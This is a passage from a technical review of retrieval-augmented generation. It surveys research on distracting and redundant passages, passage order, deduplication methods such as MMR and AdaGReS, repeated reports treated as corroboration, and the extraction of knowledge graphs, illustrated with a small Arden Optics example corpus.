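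In MisleadQA, true but inapplicable passages did almost no harm when the correct passage was also present, which seems to contradict the losses of 6 to 11 points that Amiraz and colleagues found. Several differences between the experiments could explain this. Amiraz and colleagues chose passages that scored high for distraction, some of which suggested false answers, and they included many questions that the models could not answer from memory. Each MisleadQA passage was a single claim that stated its year, place or entity outright, which probably made the mismatch easier to notice than in a long document.

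### Distraction and length

Adding distractors also makes a prompt longer, and length alone could cause errors. *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, May 2026) reports an experiment that held length nearly constant. Each prompt contained 20 excerpts of 50 words from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. One excerpt contained the answer. In the hard version, the other 19 were the passages that BM25 ranked highest among those without the answer. In the control version, the researchers replaced 15 of the 19 with passages from far down the ranking.

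| Excerpts in the prompt | Phi-2, exact match | Phi-2, F1 | Qwen2.5-1.5B, exact match | Qwen2.5-1.5B, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer excerpt alone | 52.5% | 0.704 | 51.5% | 0.683 |
| Answer, 19 hard distractors | 24.5% | 0.459 | 22.0% | 0.387 |
| Answer, 4 hard and 15 weak distractors | 30.5% | 0.516 | 26.5% | 0.455 |

The swap raised exact match by 6.0 points for Phi-2, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.0 to 11.0. Qwen gained 4.5 points, but its interval ran from −0.5 to 9.5, so the true gain could be zero. The F1 gains were statistically significant for both models. So similar passages interfere with the model's use of the correct one, apart from any effect of length.

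The experiment does not isolate the effect of prompt length. With the control prompt, Phi-2 still scored 22 points lower than with the answer excerpt alone, but that prompt contained four hard distractors, and some of the 15 replacements may also have distracted the model.

With 80-word excerpts, the swap did not improve Qwen's exact match. The hard distractors had lowered it only from 31.0% to 29.5%, so there was little to recover. The 50-word excerpts were cut closely around the answer, which made the questions easier without distractors and meant that exact match could drop further when distractors were added. Repantis and colleagues therefore advise reporting the excerpt length with any such result.

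Both reader models are small and old. In August 2026, Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (*MUDDLE*) ran a similar comparison with newer models and whole documents. They asked 270 questions, each about one document, and added two or four other documents of 10 to 40 pages, either on the same topic or chosen at random from the distractors for other questions.

| Documents in the prompt | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.3 |
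|---|---|---|---|
| Source document only | 76.3% | 73.3% | 74.4% |
| Two random documents added | 76.7% | 72.2% | 72.6% |
| Two documents on the topic added | 73.7% | 71.1% | 73.3% |
| Four random documents added | 74.8% | 71.1% | 70.7% |
| Four documents on the topic added | 70.7% | 72.6% | 68.2% |

Adding four random documents roughly tripled the amount of text but lowered GPT-5 mini's score by only 1.5 points, while adding four on-topic documents lowered it by 5.6. The difference between on-topic and random documents was significant for GPT-5 mini when results from both prompt sizes were pooled. Gemini 3.5 Flash showed no consistent effect. Each figure comes from a single run, and the on-topic documents were slightly longer than the random ones, so differences of one or two points in this table mean little.

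### Whether random text is harmless

The idea that unrelated text does no harm goes back to *The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues, 2024), which divided irrelevant passages into random and distracting ones. According to Amiraz and colleagues, the study found that only the distracting passages made answers worse. Luo and colleagues add that carefully placed random documents sometimes helped. That result led to the surprising suggestion that a system might benefit from some noise in its prompts.

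Later results do not support this as a general rule. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added one random document to each problem in eleven datasets. On MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 87.3 to 85.0, but DeepSeek-R1's fell from 80.0 to 69.0 and gpt-oss-120b's from 85.0 to 74.0.

The researchers also had a language model write distractors to match each question. With these, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell to 37.4 on MuSiQue, and from 84.0 to 33.0 on MultihopRAG, another multi-hop set. However, DeepSeek-R1's score on MultihopRAG fell 29 points with a random document and fewer than 7 with a distractor written for the question. Distraction does not easily explain this difference, and some of these numbers may reflect details of the prompts or scoring.

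The paper's headline figure, a fall of up to 80%, is for an 8-billion-parameter model and uses a harmonic mean, which gives great weight to the lowest score. That model's score on one tool-use task fell from 10.2 to 0.8, which accounts for most of the drop. With an ordinary average of the same eleven scores, the fall would be about 45%, from 48.5 to 26.8. A distractor written to match a question may also be more misleading than anything a retriever would find in a trustworthy collection.

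So random text is often cheap, but it isn't reliably harmless, and a developer has no good reason to add it on purpose.

### The order of the passages

In *Lost in the Middle* (2024), Nelson Liu and colleagues found that language models tend to overlook information in the middle of a prompt and make better use of information at the beginning and end. This finding led developers to reorder search results so that the best passages came first and last.

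Cuconasu and colleagues reproduced the position effect in a controlled test. They moved the only relevant passage through five positions among weak distractors, and Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy was 80.8% with the passage first, 79.0% with it second and 82.7% with it last. A hard distractor also had more influence at the ends than in the middle. Putting the top search results in the best positions therefore increases the influence of the most misleading passages as well as the relevant ones.

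With real search results, the advantage disappeared. The researchers arranged the top five passages in ranked order, in reverse, at random, and in two orders based on each model's preferred positions. For all four models, none of the other orders was significantly better than random. The researchers attribute this to relevant and distracting passages appearing together near the top of the results. For more than 60% of questions, the top ten passages from an embedding search included at least one hard distractor.

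Order can still matter when passages contradict each other. In the MisleadQA table, a false passage before the correct one caused nearly ten times as many errors as the same passage after it. Wang and colleagues placed the question before the passages, so the first passage was also nearest the question, and they could not tell whether its influence came from being first or from being near the question.

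In *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* (Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), most models did somewhat better when the highest-ranked passages came last, close to the question, but GPT-4o and o3-mini did better with the normal order. Closeness to the question could explain both results, but neither experiment tested this directly.

### Whether to retrieve more

Cao and colleagues, who work at Bloomberg and the University of Michigan, tested eleven models on 1,500 questions. They gave each model 5 to 100 passages from Wikipedia, found by BM25 or by embedding search, in three different orders. Their robustness measures ask whether retrieval makes an answer worse, whether additional passages make it worse, and whether the order changes it. The measure for the effect of retrieval is the no-degradation rate:

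$$\mathrm{NDR}=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{q,k,o}\mathbf{1}\big[f(q,k,o)\ge f(q,0)\big]$$

Here *f*(*q*, *k*, *o*) is the score on question *q* with *k* passages in order *o*, *f*(*q*, 0) is the score without retrieval, and *Z* is the number of combinations. The bracket equals 1 when the score with retrieval is at least as high as the score without it.

All the models scored above 80% on robustness, and GPT-4o and o3-mini scored above 90%. For most models, average accuracy generally rose as the researchers added passages. These results are a better guide to large reader models than Muthyam's results, in which a small model with a 512-token limit did best with three passages.

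The averages hide many correct answers that were lost with retrieval. Mistral Large was more accurate than o3-mini without retrieval, but its accuracy fell when it received passages. On about 14% of the questions, it gave a wrong answer with passages where it would otherwise have been right. If it had kept all of these correct answers, its accuracy with retrieval would have been about 12 points higher. Adding more passages continued to fix some answers while spoiling others.

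The no-degradation rate can make weak models look good. A model that gets every question wrong without retrieval cannot do worse with it, so it would score 100%. Larger models answer more questions correctly without retrieval, so there are more correct answers that retrieval can spoil. This probably explains why some of them scored lower than smaller models. Accuracy therefore matters as well as robustness when choosing a reader model.

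### Instructing and training the reader

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to ignore passages that don't apply. When Wang and colleagues did this, true but inapplicable passages misled models on 15.1% of questions, down from 29.3%. The models mostly declined to answer instead, and their rate of correct answers fell from 56.8% to 7.0%. Declining is right for a system that should answer only from its documents, but the instruction also lowered accuracy from 98.8% to 93.8% when the correct passage was present.

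Part of the difficulty is recognizing that a passage doesn't apply. In a separate test, the models recognized only 62.4% of the true but inapplicable passages as inapplicable. Even on questions where a model had recognized the mismatch, it still chose the wrong answer 20.3% of the time.

Cao and colleagues tried two other prompting methods. Asking the model to pick out the relevant passages before answering did not improve robustness. Giving it a draft answer from its own memory improved robustness but limited how much it could gain from retrieval.

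Training a model on distracting passages can make it more accurate. Amiraz and colleagues trained two Llama models on 800 questions with five passages each. For half the questions, one passage contained the answer and the other four were highly distracting. For the rest, all five were distracting. The largest gain was on WebQA, where the 3-billion-parameter model scored 49.7%, compared with 42.1% after training on ordinary search results.

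Most of the gain came from questions for which no passage contained the answer. On Natural Questions, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on these questions rose from 21.0% to 32.0%, while its accuracy on questions with a relevant passage fell from 62.4% to 59.8%. The extra correct answers must have come from the model's parameters. Training had rewarded the model for giving the reference answer even when all five passages were misleading, so it learned to disregard the passages and answer from its parameters. This helps with questions about famous people, but a model that searches a company's private files can't answer from its parameters and should decline when the files don't contain the answer. Training it to do so would require examples in which declining is correct.

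Lee and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it both for answering correctly and for identifying the helpful information as it reasoned. With distractors written for each question, its average score rose from 24.6 to 33.4, compared with 31.5 when only correct answers were rewarded. On MuSiQue, however, the model scored slightly lower with the extra reward (20.5) than without it (22.4). Ordinary training on example answers lowered the average to 16.7, which suggests that results depend heavily on the training method.

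### How far the problem persists in newer models

The newest models resist ordinary irrelevant text much better than most of the readers above, but they still have trouble when sources conflict. *VELD-QA* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) provides the evidence for the improvement. It tested models on questions about charts, tables and page layouts in real documents, and compared their accuracy when they saw only the pages with the evidence, the top three search results, or the whole document.

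| Model | Evidence pages only | Top three retrieved pages | Whole document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.0% | 59.4% | 56.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.0% | 71.3% | 72.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 80.2% | 72.5% | 75.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.7% | 74.9% | 79.1% |

For GPT-6 Astra and the Claude models, the loss with retrieved pages was small when the search had found all the evidence and much larger when a page was missing. So missing evidence was a bigger problem than distraction for these newer models in this test. The Gemini 2.5 models often cited the correct page but copied the wrong value from it, even when they had all the pages they needed.

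Claude Opus 5.5 scored only 2.6 points lower with whole documents, although the documents for the table and layout questions averaged 102 pages. The program read longer documents in batches and then combined the findings, so the model did not process all the irrelevant pages at once. The chart questions, a third of the benchmark, used single-page documents, which had no other pages to distract the model.

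*Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, October 2026) provides contrary evidence. It tested models with web search on questions whose answers change, such as sports records. GPT-5.4 answered 70.1% of them correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro 64.6%.

To find out why these two models failed, the researchers reran each failed question with only the pages that supported the correct answer. If the model then succeeded, they restored the other search results. If it failed again, it could evidently read the evidence but was misled by the other pages. These misleading pages were the main cause of failure. Human checks agreed closely with the automatic diagnosis.

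One of their examples concerns the record for the most Album of the Year awards. An old page says that two sound engineers are tied with four wins, which was once true. A newer page says that Taylor Swift has the most wins among artists, which is true but answers a narrower question. A model that relies on the latest page will get this wrong. Hu and colleagues found that nearly all the distractors in two earlier benchmarks were older than the correct documents. Choosing the newest document was therefore enough to answer correctly, which makes the task look easier than it is.

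The test probably overstates how often such failures occur in everyday use. Its percentages imply that it has only 144 questions, and 64 of them came from SealQA, whose questions were each revised until leading models consistently failed. Hu and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues in which reasoning models did as well with irrelevant text as without it. The kind of passage may explain the difference, since an outdated page about the right subject is much harder to dismiss than a page about something else.

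Choosing the newest source also fails when a user asks about the past. In *MINTEVAL*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested seven systems on long histories of conversations, Wikipedia edits and code changes, in which later entries revise earlier ones. The systems averaged 47.5% on questions about the current state and 21.0% on questions about an earlier one. Most errors arose in retrieving or storing the information, but the models also made mistakes when they were given the relevant version.

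## Redundant passages

An accurate, relevant passage can still take up space in the prompt without adding information, as P2 does in the Arden Optics example. Discarding P2 does not solve the problem, because the next passage in the ranking, P5, gives the wrong city.

### Where repetition comes from

Redundancy takes four main forms, and a method that detects one can miss the others.

| Kind | Where it comes from | How to detect it |
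|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | A file loaded twice, standard legal text, or two searches that return the same passage | Compare the characters |
| Near-copy | Overlapping windows, successive versions of a document, reprinted news stories | Count shared runs of words |
| One fact in different words | Separate documents about the same subject | Compare embeddings or names, with some errors |
| Fact the model already knows | Public text that was also in the training data | Ask the model without passages |

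Hybrid search is one source of exact duplicates. If a system finds the same passage by both keyword and embedding search and merges the two lists without removing duplicates, the language model receives the passage twice.

Some near-copies are deliberate, because designers often let neighbouring windows overlap so that a sentence cut off at the end of one appears whole in the next. If 800-token windows start every 400 tokens, the index holds almost every sentence twice. No two windows are identical, so a search for exact copies misses the repetition.

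To find near-copies, a program can list every run of five consecutive words in each text and calculate the Jaccard similarity of the two lists, *A* and *B*:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The Jaccard similarity of two texts is the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs in the two texts combined. P1 and P2 have six runs each and share none, so their Jaccard similarity is 0, although they state the same fact in nearly the same words. Embeddings would place P1 and P2 close together, but they would also place P3 and P5 close together, which are about different people.

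### How much of a collection is repeated

Schelpe (2026), in *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, counted the exact copies in several collections. Schelpe works for Corbenic AI, which makes a deduplication program called Merlin, and so has an interest in finding many copies. But the counts are easy to check, because a standard Python command gives the same result as Merlin.

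Removing exact copies from six academic collections with 22.2 million passages shortened the text by only 0.16%. Schelpe then built a collection to resemble a company's files, using 1,526 passages from Wikipedia revisions, successive versions of research papers, and Stack Exchange questions and answers. Removing copies there shortened the text by 24%, although only 9.4% of the passages were copies. Schelpe chose sources that keep several versions of a document, so the 24% is an example, not an estimate for companies in general. The paper also reports a figure of 80%, but it applies to chat programs that resend the whole conversation with every new message, not to retrieval.

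Removing exact copies of passages seems to do little harm to answers. In a test collection where each passage appeared about 3.5 times, Schelpe compared four models' answers to 200 questions with and without the copies. A panel of five language models found a material difference in 2.0% to 3.5% of the answer pairs. Schelpe then reviewed those pairs and lowered the rates to between 0% and 1.5%. An independent reviewer would have been better, but even the panel's rates are low, and in some of the flagged pairs the answer without copies was at least as good.

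News contains far more repetition. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, sampled 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019 and found a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9% of them. The true share is probably higher, because the sample covered only about 28% of the archive and so missed many copies. The researchers labelled 150 matched pairs with the help of an AI assistant. Of these, 52 were news-agency stories, 40 came from outlets with the same owner, 22 were other licensed material, and 27 were false matches caused by shared text such as login pages.

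Their detector, which used runs of five words, linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to the original article but none of the 200 articles that a language model had reworded. The researchers also counted how many of the names in a later report were missing from the earlier one. This separated AI rewrites from independent reports almost perfectly, but it recognized only 17% of ordinary articles that drew on the same source.

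*Reducing Redundancy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Through Chunk Filtering* (Berdyugina, Cohen and Rioual, 2026) tests ways to remove repeated passages from the index before any search. Exact matching and near-copy matching removed little. The most successful filter dropped a passage if it named exactly the same people, places, organisations and other entities as another passage. Across the study's collections, filtering shrank the index by about 25% to 36%, while the share of the reference text found in the top five results usually fell by less than 6%. Removing the same number of passages at random hurt retrieval much more.

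On the Arden Optics corpus, this filter would correctly remove either P1 or P2, which name the same person and company, and keep the other three passages. But it would also treat "Mira Holt has left Arden Optics" as a copy of P1. Berdyugina and colleagues found some evidence of such losses. They calculated how much of the reference text the best possible choice of five passages would cover. This coverage fell for some filters, which means those filters had deleted needed text. One setup lost about 36% of its passages even though its windows did not overlap, so the filter was removing more than duplicated text. The researchers did not test whether a model's answers changed.

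Repetition in the index can also help a search. P2 might match a question about a "maker of lenses" better than P1 does, and overlapping windows keep sentences at the boundaries intact. Removing repeated passages after the search keeps these benefits and still saves space in the prompt.

### Maximal marginal relevance

The standard way to do this is maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, introduced for search results and summaries. It selects passages one at a time and lowers the score of any candidate that resembles a passage it has already selected:

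$$\text{next}=\arg\max_{p\in R\setminus S}\Big[\lambda\,\mathrm{sim}(q,p)-(1-\lambda)\max_{s\in S}\mathrm{sim}(p,s)\Big]$$

Here *q* is the question, *R* is the set of candidates, and *S* is the set of passages selected so far. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. When λ is 1, the formula gives the ordinary ranking, and lower values favour variety.

For the Arden Optics question, with λ = 0.5 and three places to fill, the first choice is P1, the passage most similar to the question. The table shows the scores used to fill the other two places. The similarities are again illustrative.

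| Passage | Similarity to question | Similarity to P1 | Score for second place | Similarity to P5 | Score for third place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P2 | 0.85 | 0.98 | −0.065 | 0.50 | −0.065 |
| P3 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.085 | 0.80 | −0.090 |
| P4 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.050 | 0.40 | 0.050 |
| P5 | 0.74 | 0.50 | **0.120** | | |

MMR selects P5 second. For third place, it penalizes each remaining candidate by the higher of its similarities to P1 and P5, and P4 gets the best score. MMR has removed the copy, but the answer is still missing, and the prompt now contains two wrong cities instead of one. P3, which has the answer, was close to being selected second, but it fell to last place once P5 was in the prompt because both passages are about where a Holt was born. The formula penalizes similar passages even when they state different facts.

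Lowering λ to 0.25 would help in this tiny corpus, because P3 would take second place with a score of −0.18. In a larger collection, however, an unrelated passage with a similarity of 0.30 to the question and 0.10 to P1 would score 0 and beat P3. Systems usually limit this risk by running MMR only on a shortlist of the best search results, but the shortlist might not include P3.

### AdaGReS

The weight in MMR is usually fixed by hand, although some searches return many more copies than others. *AdaGReS*, a December 2025 paper by Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), proposes a way to calculate the weight for each question. It begins with a score for a whole set of passages *C*:

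$$F(q,C)=\alpha\sum_{c\in C}\mathrm{sim}(q,c)-\beta\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{sim}(c_i,c_j)$$

The first sum rewards similarity to the question, and the second penalizes similarity between every pair of selected passages. Checking every possible set would take too long, so the method is greedy: at each step it adds the passage *x* that raises the score most. The gain from adding *x* is

$$\Delta F(x\mid C)=\alpha\,\mathrm{sim}(q,x)-\beta\sum_{c\in C}\mathrm{sim}(x,c)$$

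Selection stops when no remaining passage would raise the score or the prompt has no room left. MMR subtracts only a candidate's highest similarity to any selected passage, while AdaGReS subtracts the sum of the candidate's similarities to all selected passages, so the AdaGReS penalty grows as the prompt fills.

To set β, the method estimates how many passages will fit, *k*, by dividing the token limit by the average passage length. It then chooses β so that the gain reaches zero at about that number. If *r* is the average similarity of the candidates to the question and *s* is their average similarity to each other, this condition is αr = β(*k* − 1)*s*, and so

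$$\beta=\frac{\alpha r}{(k-1)\,s}$$

The formula printed in the paper divides by (*k* − 1)/2 instead, which doubles the penalty. The printed weight makes the score of the whole average set zero, rather than the gain from its last passage. For example, suppose α = 1 and *k* = 3 for the Arden Optics passages, with assumed values for the three remaining similarities of 0.45 for P2 and P3, 0.70 for P2 and P4, and 0.40 for P3 and P4. The derived weight is 0.66, and the method selects P1, P5 and P4, as MMR did. With the printed weight of 1.32, it stops after P1 and P5.

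The paper also offers a guarantee for the greedy method. It relies on submodularity, a property of scores in which each item adds less as the set grows. For a score that comes within ε of this property, the paper gives the bound

$$F(\text{greedy})\ge\Big(1-\frac1e\Big)F(\text{best})-\frac{k\varepsilon}{e},\qquad \varepsilon=\beta k\delta$$

where δ is the highest similarity between any two candidates. The classic version of this result requires that adding an item never lowers the score, and that the limit be on the number of items. AdaGReS meets neither condition, because a repeated passage can lower its score and its limit is on tokens. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the token limit changes the conditions for the classic result.

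The bound can also be too weak to be useful. For the Arden Optics passages, it guarantees only a score above −1.28, while an empty prompt scores 0. The greedy method found the best possible set, which scores 1.35 but does not contain the answer.

The experiments compared AdaGReS with an ordinary top-*k* search that returned the same number of passages, using Natural Questions and a collection of documents about drugs. They measured how much the selected text overlapped with the reference text. AdaGReS did better on both collections. The researchers report gains of 8 to 15 percentage points on some difficult questions in Natural Questions but only a limited gain on the drug documents, where the embedding model often could not tell a repeated fact from a similar one. They did not compare AdaGReS with MMR, so the results do not show that calculating the weight is better than setting it by hand.

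The only evidence about answers is one example, a question about a car's airflow sensor. AdaGReS replaced a repetitive third passage with a sentence fragment, and the model wrote a longer answer. The extra material, on altitude and the symptoms of a faulty sensor, is in none of the three passages, so it came from the model's parameters.

### When repetition is evidence

Removing every repeated claim can discard useful information. If two reporters separately confirmed that Mira Holt founded Arden Optics, P2 makes the claim more credible. If both passages come from one press release, it doesn't. For two independent reports, *r*₁ and *r*₂, Bayes' rule gives the odds that a claim is true (*T*) and not false (*F*):

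$$\frac{P(T\mid r_1,r_2)}{P(F\mid r_1,r_2)}=\frac{P(T)}{P(F)}\times\frac{P(r_1\mid T)}{P(r_1\mid F)}\times\frac{P(r_2\mid T)}{P(r_2\mid F)}$$

Suppose two newspapers report a claim, and each is four times as likely to report it if it is true as if it is false. If the reports are independent, together they multiply the odds that the claim is true by 16. If the second newspaper automatically reprints the first, its report would follow the first whether or not the claim were true, so the two reports multiply the odds by only 4.

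Language models often fail to make this distinction. Metales and colleagues gave four models 80 false claims about invented people, supported by reports from invented news outlets, and asked whether each claim was true. The table shows how often the models accepted the claims.

| Reports in the prompt | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 14B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
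| Three identical reports | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three reports in different words | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three identical reports, with a note that they are one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |

The two small models accepted far more claims when given copies, and the note made no significant difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate rose from 64% to 76%, which was not a statistically significant change, and with the note it rejected or declined to judge every claim. But it accepted every claim when given three differently worded reports, which could just as easily have been rewrites of one story. When a note said they were rewrites, it still accepted 36% of the claims.

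The models could not have known the facts about the invented people, and they accepted true claims at nearly the same rates as false ones. The experiment therefore measures how much the reports influenced the models, not how well the models detect lies. More copies did not always have more influence. With ten copies, acceptance was 44% for Llama and 50% for phi4, partly because phi4 sometimes ran out of space before answering.

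It matters whether the models respond to the number of sources or to the repeated text. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, separated the two in tests of 13 open models. Each prompt held conflicting tables of facts about a fictional person, place or thing, one from a government agency and one from a social media user. Most models preferred the agency. The researchers then added support for the social media version in three ways:

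| Support for the social media version | Average shift in preference |
|---|---|
| The table appears twice, from two users | 33.9 points |
| The table appears twice, from the same user | 30.0 points |
| The table appears once, with both users named | 6.2 points |

Repeated text had a large effect, while a second source had very little. Both tables with repeated text led the models to prefer social media to the government agency. Instructing the models to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition reduced the effect but usually did not restore the original preference. Additional training combined with a similar instruction worked better, cutting the effect by 79% for a small Gemma model in one comparison.

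In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) tested how paraphrased repetition affects models' answers to yes-or-no questions on which web pages disagree. Each model received documents that opposed its initial answer. For a Gemini 2.5 model, paraphrases of one document eventually reversed the answer on 75.6% of questions, while distinct documents did so on 63.7%. Three other models showed the same pattern.

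These results don't show that a paraphrase is more persuasive than a new source. When the answer changed, it took an average of 2.2 paraphrases but only 1.4 distinct documents. The collection had fewer than five documents on each side of a question on average, while a program could produce as many paraphrases as the test required, so paraphrases may have changed the answer more often partly because more of them were available. When the prompt began with one document from each side, repetition had less influence on Llama-3.1-70B, though not always on the smaller models.

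These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may handle copies better. For now, a system that answers from news or the open web should not leave the model to work out which reports are independent. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into 15,084 real articles and showed the model only one report from each group of detected copies. This reduced the share of copied lies that phi4 accepted to 9%, from between 57% and 67%, and lowered its acceptance of true claims by 2.4 percentage points. When the copies were AI rewrites with invented details added, phi4 still accepted 34% of the lies. The method also cannot detect outlets that agree to publish the same lie without copying each other.

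It may be better to include the text once and list its sources, which saves space without hiding real corroboration. The 6-point shift in the tests by Schuster and colleagues suggests that models may give the extra sources too little weight. An application that depends on corroboration may therefore need to count independent sources separately.

### Facts the model already knows

A passage can also repeat what is already in the model's parameters. Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Zero-RAG* that such passages can make answers worse. When they took questions that a model had answered correctly without retrieval and added the passage containing the relevant fact, accuracy fell by about 20 points. The loss was larger in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026), where a 7-billion-parameter model lost 41.6 points when it received passages containing the answer and 51.2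 points with ordinary search results.

These figures overstate the harm somewhat. The selected questions begin with a score of 100%, so any change counts as a loss, including a lucky guess that the model does not repeat. For all questions together, the loss was much smaller. The 7-billion-parameter model already knew the answers to 18.5% of the questions, and ordinary retrieval raised its score on the remaining 81.5% by 8.0 points. The net change was

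$$0.815\times 8.0-0.185\times 51.2\approx -3.0\text{ points}$$

Passages that contained the answer produced a net gain of 4.2 points. Retrieval generally improved the accuracy of the larger models that Cao and colleagues tested, so the negative result does not apply to all reader models.

Retrieval can also cause problems when a question has a false premise. A model may know that a person never won a prize and correctly reject a question about when they won it. *IRB* (2026), a paper on generating factual tests automatically, found that accurate retrieval made models more likely to try to answer such questions. Obviously irrelevant passages did less harm because the models ignored them.

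One remedy is to skip retrieval when the reader model can answer without it. Zero-RAG trains a classifier (the router) to predict this from the question. It also trains the reader to answer correctly despite irrelevant passages, and removes sentences from the index if the reader can already answer questions about them. To score a sentence, a language model writes questions about it, and the score is the share that the reader answers correctly without seeing the sentence. Wikipedia has 138 million sentences, too many to test individually, so Zero-RAG trains a smaller model to predict the scores.

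The results for Llama-3.3-70B allow these steps to be separated. HotpotQA contains multi-hop questions, and EntityQuestions contains simple questions about people, places and things.

| System | PopQA | HotpotQA | TriviaQA | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no retrieval | 16.3 | 46.2 | 81.4 | 52.0 |
| Original model, always retrieves | 16.4 | 43.4 | 79.3 | 50.7 |
| Trained reader, always retrieves | 38.9 | 49.1 | 81.5 | 65.2 |
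| Trained reader with router | 35.8 | 51.3 | 82.7 | 63.7 |
| Trained reader with router, 30% of index removed | 34.8 | 48.5 | 82.4 | 60.4 |

Training the reader produced most of the improvement. Adding the router raised scores on HotpotQA and TriviaQA but lowered them on PopQA and EntityQuestions, probably because it sometimes skipped retrieval when the model needed it to answer correctly. Removing 30% of the index made retrieval 22% faster but lowered scores on all four sets, although the paper describes this as pruning without compromising performance. The trained reader with the full index and no router scored higher than the pruned system on three of the four.

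A retrieved passage that agrees with the model's answer may not be independent confirmation. If the model learned a fact from Wikipedia and the retriever returns the same Wikipedia article, the system has only one source. If that source is wrong, the agreement makes the error look more certain. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) tested twelve models and found that outside evidence persuaded them more easily when it supported an answer they already considered likely, even a wrong one. An outside source that repeats a model's typical mistakes is therefore more harmful than one that makes the same number of random mistakes.

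Skipping retrieval avoids this false confirmation, but it leaves the model with no passage to cite and no way to detect that a fact has changed since training. If the index omits facts the model can already supply, the same drawbacks apply to every later question about those facts, and the index has to be rebuilt when the model is replaced.

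## How retrieval from a knowledge graph works

A knowledge graph can store a fact once, even if many passages report it. P1 and P2 both become the triple (Mira Holt, founded, Arden Optics), and a program can then move from Mira Holt to the graph's other facts about her. Graph retrieval is any form of RAG that uses a graph to find its evidence. The systems differ in how they build and search the graph, and they may give the reader triples, passages or summaries.

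### Graphs that already exist

People have built some knowledge graphs by hand. Wikidata, a free database that volunteers edit, records facts about people, places and works under named properties such as "place of birth". Companies keep similar facts in their own databases, and a program can often convert those facts to triples without a language model.

Tadayon and Gupta (2026), in *Graphs RAG at Scale*, converted the records of 1,104 investment products from Capital Group, where both work, into triples. Each record was a nested list of attributes and values. Their program took the fund's short name as the head entity, the attribute as the relation and the value as the tail entity, giving triples such as (AMCAP-F3, fundType, Growth). It produced more than 650,000 triples in about four minutes. The same record always gives the same triples, so the conversion adds no errors, though it copies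 any already in the database.

Such graphs have two common formats. The Resource Description Framework (RDF) stores everything as triples. A labelled property graph also lets nodes and edges carry attributes, so the edge between Mira Holt and Arden Optics could hold the year of founding. Tadayon and Gupta built both. The automatic conversion to RDF produced about 9,000 different relation names, while the property graph, whose structure they designed carefully, has 57. A model needs these names to write queries, and 57 fit easily in a prompt.

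### Extracting a graph from text

Most documents don't come with a database, so a language model has to build the graph from the text. It reads one passage at a time and lists the entities, usually with a type and a short description. For P5 it would list Jon Holt, Mira Holt, Oslo and perhaps "Arden".

Longer passages require fewer model calls but make the model miss more of what appears early in the passage, according to *From Local to Global* (Edge, Trinh and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced Microsoft GraphRAG. The paper used passages of 600 tokens. The software's documentation, Microsoft's *Indexing Dataflow*, gives a default of 300 and reports good results with 1,200 when the program asks the model to go over the passage again.

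In the same call, the model names the relations between the entities. *Query-Aware Flow Diffusion for Graph-Based RAG with Retrieval Guarantees* (2026) prints in full a prompt that has the model give a source entity, a target entity, a description, keywords and a strength for each relationship. A designer can restrict the model to a fixed list of relation names or let it choose its own. If the model chooses, it may extract "has founded" from P1 and "founds" from P2, which leaves the graph with two names for one relation.

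The model may also write down more than the text supports. In an example from Edge and colleagues, Quantum Systems acquired the chipmaker NeoChip in 2016, and NeoChip's shares have just begun trading. The model is meant to extract the claim that "Quantum Systems owned NeoChip from 2016 until NeoChip became publicly traded". But the passage doesn't say when the ownership ended, and Quantum Systems might still hold most of the shares. Edge and colleagues describe extraction as a kind of summarising that can state things the text leaves implicit.

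Next, the program merges duplicates. In the 2024 paper, Microsoft GraphRAG merged entities whose names matched exactly. According to the current documentation, it merges entities with the same name and type. Either rule would leave "Arden" and "Arden Optics" as separate nodes. Edge and colleagues argue that this does little harm in their system, because the program usually puts such duplicates in the same group when it summarises the graph. Merging two different people is worse for a question about one of them. If the collection also mentioned a swimmer called Mira Holt who was born in Bodø, the program would merge the two women, and the founder of Arden Optics would have two birthplaces in the graph.

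Microsoft GraphRAG also merges all relationships with the same source and target, and a language model condenses their descriptions into one. "Mira Holt founded Arden Optics" and "Mira Holt left Arden Optics" would become a single edge, and the graph would keep both facts only if the condensed description included them.

Finally, the program records which passages each entity and relation came from. With these links, a system can show the reader the original wording, and a person can check whether the model extracted the fact correctly. For the Arden Optics corpus, a careful extraction gives five triples:

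| Triple | Source |
|---|---|
| (Mira Holt, founded, Arden Optics) | P1, P2 |
| (Mira Holt, born in, Tromsø) | P3 |
| (Arden Optics, has office in, Bergen) | P4 |
| (Jon Holt, brother of, Mira Holt) | P5 |
| (Jon Holt, born in, Oslo) | P5 |

### Formal queries

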